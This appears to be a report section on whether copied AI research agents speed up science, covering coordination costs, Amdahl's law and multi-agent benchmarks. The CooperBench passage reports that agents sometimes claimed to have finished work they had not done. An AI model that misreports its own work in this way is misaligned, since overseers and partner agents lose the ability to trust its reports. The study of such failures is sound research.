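Patel also says in a footnote that sharing everything could make communication less useful, because having to fit a message into a limited number of symbols compresses information into insight.

#### Goals, waiting and combining

Copies have no careers of their own, and Trammell adds that they will presumably not be tempted to leave and start a competing company. But they can still work toward conflicting goals, because the people who use them have careers. If the microbiologist and the chemist each direct their own copy, one copy will prepare the paper for immediate submission while the other plans another six months of measurements.

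Copies can also create a new problem if the people they work for can't keep track of what they do. Patel expects the conflict between a firm's managers and its shareholders to get worse with AI managers, who would know everything, while shareholders would know as little as they do now. A laboratory head would be in much the same position as the shareholders. The ICMJE's rules make her accountable for the whole paper, so somebody has to explain to her what the copies did, and she can read only so much in a day.

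Waits are shorter because a copy has no other projects and can start as soon as its input arrives. But the chemist's instrument can still measure only so many samples a day, and a copy that needs those measurements waits as long as a person would. In AI research, the scarce resource is often computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Adding copies without adding chips would lengthen the queue for experiments.

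Combining results should be easier for copies because they have the same habits. Two copies would probably label flasks the same way, which would have prevented the mismatch between the student's table and the chemist's. But copies may still make different choices when their circumstances differ. One might count days from when it added the bacteria and another from the first measurement. Both choices are sensible, but someone has to notice the difference before joining the tables.

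### Making each conversation shorter

Faster communication allows larger teams, but not unlimited ones. In the earlier forty-hour example, every pair of workers confers for an hour a week, and the team's productive hours peak at 420 with about twenty people. If each pair of copies needs only six minutes a week, a team of n has n(40.1 − 0.1n) productive hours. This peaks at 4,020 hours with about 200 workers, which is nearly ten times the hours with ten times as many workers.

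At the peak, each worker spends half the week conferring, and in a team of 401, conferring would take the whole week. Patel imagines Google with a million AI software engineers. If every pair of them had to confer, just 0.14 seconds a week per pair would take up each engineer's full forty hours.

Nobody would organise a million workers that way. If each conversation takes six minutes, one coordinator can talk to 400 workers in a week, so a million workers need 2,500 coordinators, and those need seven coordinators of their own. A finding may have to pass through four coordinators to get from one worker to another, and each has to judge what the next one needs to hear.

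Patel proposes copying the chief executive. Copies of one AI would replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers and make every decision from "a single coherent vision." This would help with disagreements about strategy. But unless the managers merge their memories, two of them can make incompatible decisions about the same product because neither knows what the other has just approved.

### Work that has to happen in order

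Even copies that coordinated perfectly could not speed up a project without limit. Sotala gives the standard formula, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl published in 1967. If workers can share a fraction f of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence, then n workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose 5% of the work is sequential, so f is 0.95. Ten copies are then 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred are 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand are 19.6 times as fast. Adding more copies can't make the work more than 20 times as fast, because it doesn't shorten the sequential 5%.

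The softener project takes a year, and the bacteria need three weeks to grow. Even if copies did everything else instantly, the project would take three weeks, so it could go at most about 17 times as fast. If the first result leads to a second experiment, the bacteria need six weeks and the limit drops to less than nine times.

Research on AI has similar delays. Trammell explains that some of the computations in training a model have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs at once, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips. Researchers also can't test every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, so researchers have to use the results of one experiment to choose the next.

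One partial way around the limit is that a digital mind may run faster, which would shorten sequential thinking as well as shared work. Sotala calculates that even a 10% difference in speed gives the faster mind more than an extra month each year. Greater speed would shorten the planning between two experiments but would not make the bacteria grow faster.

The other is to take on a bigger problem. Sotala cites a reply to Amdahl by John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that the shareable part of a problem usually grows as people add data, while the sequential part stays about the same. Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, five of them sequential. In the same 100 hours, a hundred copies could do the five sequential hours and 9,500 hours of shared work. If they had enough flasks, they could test a hundred times as many strains.

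The limit therefore affects how soon researchers can answer one question more than how many questions they can answer. It slows science as a whole only where each question depends on the answer to the one before. Such dependence is common, but no formula gives the share of scientific work that must be done in sequence, and the 5% here is only an example.

### The exponent λ

Economists who model technological progress usually represent the losses from working in parallel with a single exponent, λ. It comes from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, a different economist from the Benjamin Jones who wrote about the burden of knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues give its usual form as

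Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and Ȧ is the rate at which technology improves. If β is above zero, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth as technology advances. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, doubling the number raises the rate by less than that, which is called a parallelisation penalty. The increase is 41% at λ = 0.5 and 68% at λ = 0.75.

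The next table shows how many times faster progress becomes when only the number of researchers rises, under this exponent and under the limit from sequential work.

| Increase in researchers | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | 5% sequential work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 10 | 32 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 178 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 31,623 | just under 20 |

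The choice of formula matters little for a tenfold increase in the number of researchers, but it matters more than anything else in the calculation for a millionfold increase, which only copying could plausibly provide.

#### What the estimates of λ are based on

λ cannot be determined from past data alone. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a combined "return to R&D" for AI research, which in Jones's model is λ divided by β. They take algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given ability, to have tripled each year. Research effort, including staff and computing power for experiments, also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. That is consistent with λ and β both being 0.5 or both being 0.75, but a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress by 32 times in the first case and 178 times in the second.

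In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two members of the group describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration also relies mostly on growth rates from years when people did nearly all AI research.

The same is true of work from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ran their model many times with parameter values drawn from ranges they had chosen. They call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, could find no justification for the paper's estimate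 of diminishing returns to parallel labour.

In the British biology laboratories, the number of papers rose with group size to the power 0.57. This exponent is an imperfect substitute for a measurement of copied AI researchers, because papers are not the same as progress and the low exponent may only mean that the leaders contributed more than the people they hired. An operator who copied the leader instead of adding students would avoid that part of the decline in papers per person. The exponent for copies could therefore be higher than for people, but there is little evidence so far of how much higher.

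#### Why a constant exponent may be wrong

Trammell objects to the formula because, with a constant λ above zero, it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. His counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

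Trammell proposes that the amount of useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work. If existing tools let at most 200 copies work together usefully, running a thousand would add nothing until somebody improved the tools. His example of such a tool is the software that Anthropic, an AI company, developed for running agents in teams.

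The consequences depend on how fast this "parallelization technology" improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than technology in general, automated research can still accelerate without limit, but this takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says that this rate of improvement has barely been studied, so his argument gives a reason to doubt the usual forecasts but doesn't provide a better forecast.

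### Whether copies would repeat each other's work

A second identical paper or blueprint adds almost nothing to the first, so extra researchers help only if they do different work. This is a particular problem for copied AI researchers, because their identical training may lead them all to the same idea.

The obvious reply is to assign the copies different tasks. Suppose there are ten promising ways to look for a bacterium that breaks down the softener. Five people who each pick one at random will try about 4.1 different ways on average, because some will pick the same one. Five copies with the same favourite will try only one way, unless each is assigned a different one from a list. A coordinator can write such a list quickly, and copies have no reason to resent an unpromising assignment.

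Assigning tasks prevents copies from repeating each other's work, but the coordinator can assign only the approaches it thinks of. If the coordinator is another copy and can think of only six of the ten approaches, a team of ten copies will cover six. Two different models that can each think of six, with three in common, would cover nine. Trammell similarly suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. Copies are also likely to miss the same mistakes when they check each other's conclusions.

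The list also goes out of date. When one copy discovers that a whole family of bacteria is useless, the coordinator has to reassign every copy that was about to test a member of that family. This happens more often the faster the copies work, so updating the assignments takes up some of the time they save by not duplicating work.

These weaknesses may not be permanent. Trammell thinks that developers could eventually use further training to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains. Shulman had similarly suggested educating thousands of copies of emulations in different ways and using the most successful ones as the template for the next generation. But copies that have learned to think differently share fewer concepts and habits, so they would have more to explain to each other. A laboratory would have to decide how much ease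 of communication to give up for a wider range of ideas.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what size additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

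## Tests of AI agents working in groups

Researchers have started to run tests of the kind Trammell proposes, mostly with groups of two to nine agents, which are usually copies of one language model. The models in the controlled tests date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the success rates are out of date. The reasons groups failed may still apply, because some of them come from the agents having separate memories, as agents built on better models would too.

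### Why the budgets have to be equal

A group of agents usually does more computing than a single agent, so a higher score may only reflect the extra computing. Developers measure this computing in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Suppose one agent solves 40% of a set of problems using 10,000 tokens per problem, and five agents working together solve 50% using 10,000 tokens each per problem. The group scores higher, but a single agent with 50,000 tokens per problem might have solved 55%. Researchers have to give the group and the single agent the same total number of tokens to find out how much working together helps or hurts.

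Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five kinds of group on questions that require several linked facts. In the simplest kind, a planner splits the question into steps, each worker does one step and passes on the result, and a final agent writes the answer. In the other four, the agents either debate, take on different roles, divide the question into parallel parts, or answer independently before a judge picks the best answer.

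At the smallest budget, 100 tokens, the single agent often did worse than the groups, but no design could reason usefully with so little. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% accuracy across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 38.0% for debate and 37.6% for the chain of workers. The groups were almost as accurate, but they gained nothing from working together and used more of their budgets.

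Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's working memory, and M the messages that a group makes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. In words, a summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. If the softener team's chemist reports only that the level fell by half, the statistician no longer has the readings that would have revealed the fault in the instrument. A single agent that has all of C could write the same summary for itself and answer from that, so it should do at least as well as the group.

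The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of its memory. Real models can overlook a fact in a long or cluttered text, and Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up then. The argument also assumes that the group starts from the same material as the single agent. In research, five agents can read five different sets of papers, which together might not fit into one agent's working memory. Their messages can then contain information that the single agent never saw.

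Equal token budgets are also hard to enforce. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate scored 66% on one set of questions and the single agent scored 60%, although both had a budget of 500 tokens. Tran and Kiela found that a single call to a Gemini model tends to stop reasoning well short of its budget. A group makes several calls, so it can produce more reasoning with the same budget.

Even a test with exactly equal budgets doesn't account for speed, which is the main attraction of running copies of an agent. Five agents can use 10,000 tokens each in about the time one agent uses 10,000. An equal-budget test measures how much computing the group wastes, but a laboratory in a hurry with money to spare may accept that waste.

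### Which tasks benefit from a group

Answering a question from memory needs no tools, while research usually does. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents on six kinds of work that require tools, such as a search engine or a program that edits files. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the largest of them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and organised the groups in four ways:

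- Independent agents never communicate, and their outputs are simply joined together at the end.
- In a centralised group, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised group, all the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator, but its members can also send each other some messages directly.

The table shows the share of tasks that a single agent, independent agents and a centralised group completed.

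| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

On average, groups of agents had a success rate only 0.3% lower than that of single agents, but they did 81% better in financial analysis and 70% worse in Minecraft planning.

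The difference comes from how easily the work divides. To analyse a company, one agent can read its official filings while another follows news about regulation and a third looks at its operations. The coordinator then combines their findings. In Minecraft, an agent has to look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object, in that order. The groups gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although a single agent could see both immediately, and they used up their budgets on messages to each other.

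The softener project includes both kinds of work. Agents could easily divide up a literature search on ten strains of bacteria, but choosing each experiment based on the results of the last seems more like the Minecraft tasks.

A coordinator also catches mistakes. Agents in centralised groups failed to use facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16–25% for single agents. Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This is an estimate of how much extra work errors cause, based on the records of each attempt, rather than a count of failed tasks. Groups failed at most about 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

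#### How communication grows with the group

A single agent needed an average of 7.2 rounds of reasoning per task. A group of independent agents needed 11.4, a debating group 26.1, a group with a coordinator 27.7 and a hybrid group 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of rounds rises as group size to the power 1.72, so doubling the group more than triples the rounds. The exponent is close to the 2 that would result if every pair of agents had to confer. But the curve is based on averages for the different structures, so it partly reflects how the groups communicated rather than how large they were.

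They also tested groups of up to nine agents directly. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With a coordinator, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and less from adding agents beyond five, and its debating groups peaked at a smaller size than Flash's.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports an optimum of about eight agents for building applications, but this is the number at which each agent uses the fewest tokens. Total token use kept rising with larger groups, and low use per agent does not make the application better or cheaper. For example, if one agent uses 800 tokens and a group of eight uses 300 each, average use falls by more than half but total use triples.

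#### Two reasons for caution

Kim and colleagues gave every design the same total reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per attempt. But they also report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised groups, although the two succeeded about equally often. The groups must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because their messages did not count towards the budget. If so, the comparison favours groups and understates how much they lose to coordination.

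They also conclude that additional agents stop helping once a single agent can complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This would matter a lot, because models pass 45% on more kinds of work as they improve. However, the evidence for the threshold is weak, because it depends on a statistical interaction that is no longer clearly significant once they account for all 260 results coming from just six sets of tasks. Debating agents also did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks (66% against 63%), where the threshold implies they should do worse. The link between the structure of a task and the benefit of a group seems more reliable, because the records of individual attempts show how it arises.

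### Two copies working on one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination more directly, using 652 programming tasks built from 12 widely used software libraries. In each task, two agents each have to add a different feature. The features are compatible, but both require changes to the same or closely related parts of the program. The agents work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. When they finish, the researchers merge the two versions and test both features.

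Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both features. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, and raising that limit did not improve the results, so a lack of computing doesn't explain the gap.

This is close to a direct test of the argument for copies. Both members of a pair had the same training, so they knew the same programming languages and had the same habits. But each could see only its own feature and not the other's code, and this halved their success rate.

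In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell further as agents were added, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent brought its own feature, some of this decline would occur even without coordination problems, because there would be more features to get right. If the features succeeded or failed independently, a 68.6% chance of completing two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual results were worse, so the larger groups probably did have more trouble coordinating.

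#### What the messages achieved

The agents spent up to 20% of their actions communicating. Their messages made conflicts between the two versions of the code less likely, but pairs that could communicate did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that could not.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. Two agents can easily agree that one will change lines 50 to 80 and the other lines 90 to 120. In one example, a pair did so but never discussed which values their code should use, so the merged program failed. The student and the chemist on the softener project could make the same mistake by agreeing on who fills in which columns of a table but not on how to number the flasks.

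Planning early was associated with fewer conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often. Agents that asked many questions had more conflicts, probably because they asked after problems had begun.

The researchers read the records of 50 failed runs to find out why they had failed. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, sometimes after reporting that it had finished. In the other 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. Faster messaging would not fix most of these problems.

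CooperBench can't show whether agents coordinate worse than people. Khatua and colleagues contrast their result with human teams, which usually get more done when they add people, but no people took part in their test. The human studies also mostly measure how much a team produces in a fixed time. In the crisis-mapping experiment, for example, larger teams had more total working hours. CooperBench keeps the amount of work the same and doesn't measure how long it takes.

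### Why groups of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked beyond two-agent programming in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems for running groups of agents, and built a list of failure types by closely reading 150 of the records. The types include ignoring what another agent has said, repeating steps, losing track of the conversation and going ahead without asking about an unclear instruction. A single agent can also repeat a step or misread an instruction, so the list covers more than coordination failures. They also note that groups often bring only minimal gains on standard tests.

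Giving each agent its own memory solves some of these problems but creates others. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), agents that keep their own records have no shared conversation history to lose. But when agents work for different people and keep private information, one may never discover that another has a skill it needs. This could easily happen on the softener project if the microbiologist and the chemist each had their own agent.

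Agents can also fail by agreeing. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated the probability of events. In one case, they criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in a chain, and the last ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, but the first resembles Evans's concern that consensus makes large human teams conservative.

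None of these lists shows how common each failure is in ordinary use. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, examined only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Agents may ignore each other's messages just as often in discussions that reach the right answer.

### A lead agent and its searchers

Developers have used agents on larger jobs than those in these tests. Two detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which built the systems and sells the models, and neither compares its system with an alternative given the same amount of computing.

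Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers complicated questions by searching the web and a company's documents. A lead agent plans the search and divides it among other agents, which work in parallel, each with its own memory, and send back summaries of what they find. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to search further.

In Anthropic's internal test, a group of Claude Sonnet 4 searchers led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Much of the gain probably comes from additional computing. Anthropic's groups typically use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about four times). In a public test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Kim and colleagues, who tried to hold reasoning budgets equal, found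 a gain of at most 9% on a related test.

The searchers duplicated work when their instructions were vague. When the lead agent told them to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis and two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Early versions of the system also created as many as 50 agents for a simple question, and agents distracted one another with constant updates.

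Anthropic solved most of this by having the lead agent write better assignments. Each searcher now receives a goal, a format for its answer, advice on which tools and sources to use, and limits on what to cover. The lead agent also has rules for how many agents to use, such as one for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research. It reduces duplication by coordinating more at the start, much as a laboratory head might when dividing up a project.

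The lead agent still had to wait for every searcher in a batch to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. It couldn't redirect the searchers while they worked, and they couldn't communicate with each other. Letting all the agents work without waiting for each other would reduce the delay, but Anthropic expected this to make it harder to combine results and keep the agents' information consistent.

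Running several searchers at once, and letting each use several tools at once, still cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. A single agent can also use several tools at once, so working as a group may account for only part of the speedup. Anthropic also warned that most programming is less suitable than research for such a system, because fewer parts of the work can be done independently.

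### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Eight months later, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a group for programming anyway. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

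The agents had no coordinator and no way to send messages. Each chose its own next task and claimed it by putting a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that stored the code made the second one choose another. After finishing, an agent merged its changes with everyone else's. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

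This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to build Linux, which is in effect a single test. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's solutions, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one.

Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files. Each agent received different files, so the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

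A research project usually has no equivalent of GCC. If somebody already had a reliable method for finding out which bacteria break down the softener, there would be little need for the project. The chemist can isolate part of a problem by testing a sample with a known concentration, but she can't check a new discovery against a finished version of it. The compiler project shows that a clever test can make it possible to divide a task, but such a test may depend on somebody having already solved the problem.

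The agents also kept writing code for functions the program already had. Carlini gave one agent the job of finding and merging the duplicates. Others worked on documentation, speed and the overall design. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic tests that rejected such changes. The tests helped, but he could not fix several remaining faults, and he thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

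Nobody gave the same job and budget to a single agent, so the project doesn't show how much the group helped. Chris Lattner, who has created several well-known programming tools, reviewed the result independently. He was generally impressed, but found that it resembled a competent textbook compiler more than an experimental one, which fits a job whose basic design was already well known.

### Whether copies have the same ideas

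The sixteen agents' choice of the same bug is weak evidence that copies think alike, because sixteen human programmers with the same failing test would probably have started with that bug too. To find out whether similar training makes agents duplicate each other's ideas, researchers have to give them a task with many good answers.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Its best-known example is that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into only two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this example with several methods, none of which supported the two clusters.

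Schaeffer and colleagues also question the original study's comparison between answers to the same request and answers to unrelated ones. Two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe, whoever writes them. When they used a stricter comparison, some similarity remained, but much of the original effect came from the answers sharing a topic. They do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind exists.

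More usefully for a laboratory, they found that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied. The original study had concluded that such measures were inadequate and that developers would have to change how they train models. An operator could easily get some variety from copies, for example by telling each one to begin with a different family of bacteria. But a metaphor can be unusual without being useful, so this doesn't show that the additional research ideas would be good.

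Scientific criticism is closer to research. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper much more often than two people did. The overlap was 20.9% between two AI reviewers, 3.4% between two people, and 5.1% between an AI reviewer and a person.

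The loss from duplication may be modest even though the ratio is large. Suppose each reviewer makes ten criticisms, and the overlap is the share of those that a second reviewer also makes. Two people would then make about 19.7 different criticisms between them, and two AI reviewers about 17.9. The loss grows with every additional reviewer, so similarity would matter much more for a hundred copies than for two. Mixing people and AI reviewers may be a simple remedy, since replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer hardly reduced the variety of a panel.

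Mixing different AI models has worked less well so far. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed groups on web searches. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups using only the stronger model, while those that debated scored about 2 points higher. The mixed groups included weaker models, which probably explains much of the shortfall. Different ideas are also less useful in web searches, which have a single right answer, than in choosing what to study.

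### Which human costs the agents still have

AI agents mostly don't need to teach each other a profession. The compiler agents already knew how to program, whereas a human team might have needed a specialist for each type of processor. But the agents did have to learn about the project. Each session began with an empty memory, so the agent first had to read notes that earlier sessions had left. A person who works on a project for two weeks learns the background once, while Carlini's project ran nearly 2,000 sessions that each had to learn it again. Agents read quickly enough to make this practical, but saved states or longer memories would reduce the amount of repeated reading.

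No disputes over credit arose in the tests, but the tests were unlikely to produce any because all the agents in a group usually worked for one operator with one goal. Agents spend less time waiting for each other than people do, but a group of agents can still be delayed by its slowest member, as a human team can.

Of the problems in coordinating agents, combining their results has eased the least. In CooperBench, two agents that could each program well often wrote code that did not work together, and identical training did little to prevent this. Duplicated effort also persists, but it is easier to prevent. Agents can reserve tasks in a text file with almost no effort, but this works only if someone can divide the job into tasks that are really separate.

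Human teams have no exact counterpart to the agents' false reports of finished work. People also break promises, but a statistician who says he has cleaned the data has usually done at least some of the work. If agents can't rely on each other's reports, they have to check them, which uses up some of the effort they save by sharing a language and habits. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents attach evidence a partner can check, such as the exact lines of code they have agreed on. This seems promising and easy to do, but they did not test how much it would help.

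### Checking the work of agents

People still have to decide whether the result is right. Carlini rarely coordinated the agents himself, but he spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that guided them. The tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would have solved the wrong problem. He also warns that it is easy to see a program pass its tests and assume the job is done. Lattner similarly concludes from the compiler that design and oversight become more important as AI takes over writing code.

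Anthropic's research system needed human checking too. People who tried it noticed that it chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over more reliable sources such as academic papers, which the automatic tests had missed. The developers then added advice about source quality to the agents' instructions.

Checking can become a bottleneck because it doesn't speed up when an operator adds copies of an agent. If the head of the softener laboratory needs an hour to check an analysis and has 20 hours a week for it, she can approve at most 20 analyses a week, whether five agents produce them or five hundred. Her checking becomes part of the sequential work that, in Amdahl's formula, limits the whole project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a longitudinal study of a company with a "2x" mandate, names this problem in its title.

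She could have other agents do some of the checking. In the study of *Nature* papers, 81.8% of the criticisms that only AI reviewers made were correct. That is accurate enough to be useful, but about nine of every 50 such criticisms would be wrong, and she would have to find out which. A second or third AI reviewer would add little protection against errors that all the copies miss.

Automatic tests can save her more work in software than in the laboratory. A computer can run thousands of tests on a compiler overnight, but someone has to repeat a three-week experiment to check whether a bacterium really breaks down the softener. She can still spend her hours where mistakes would do the most damage, for instance by checking the plan before anyone fills the flasks.
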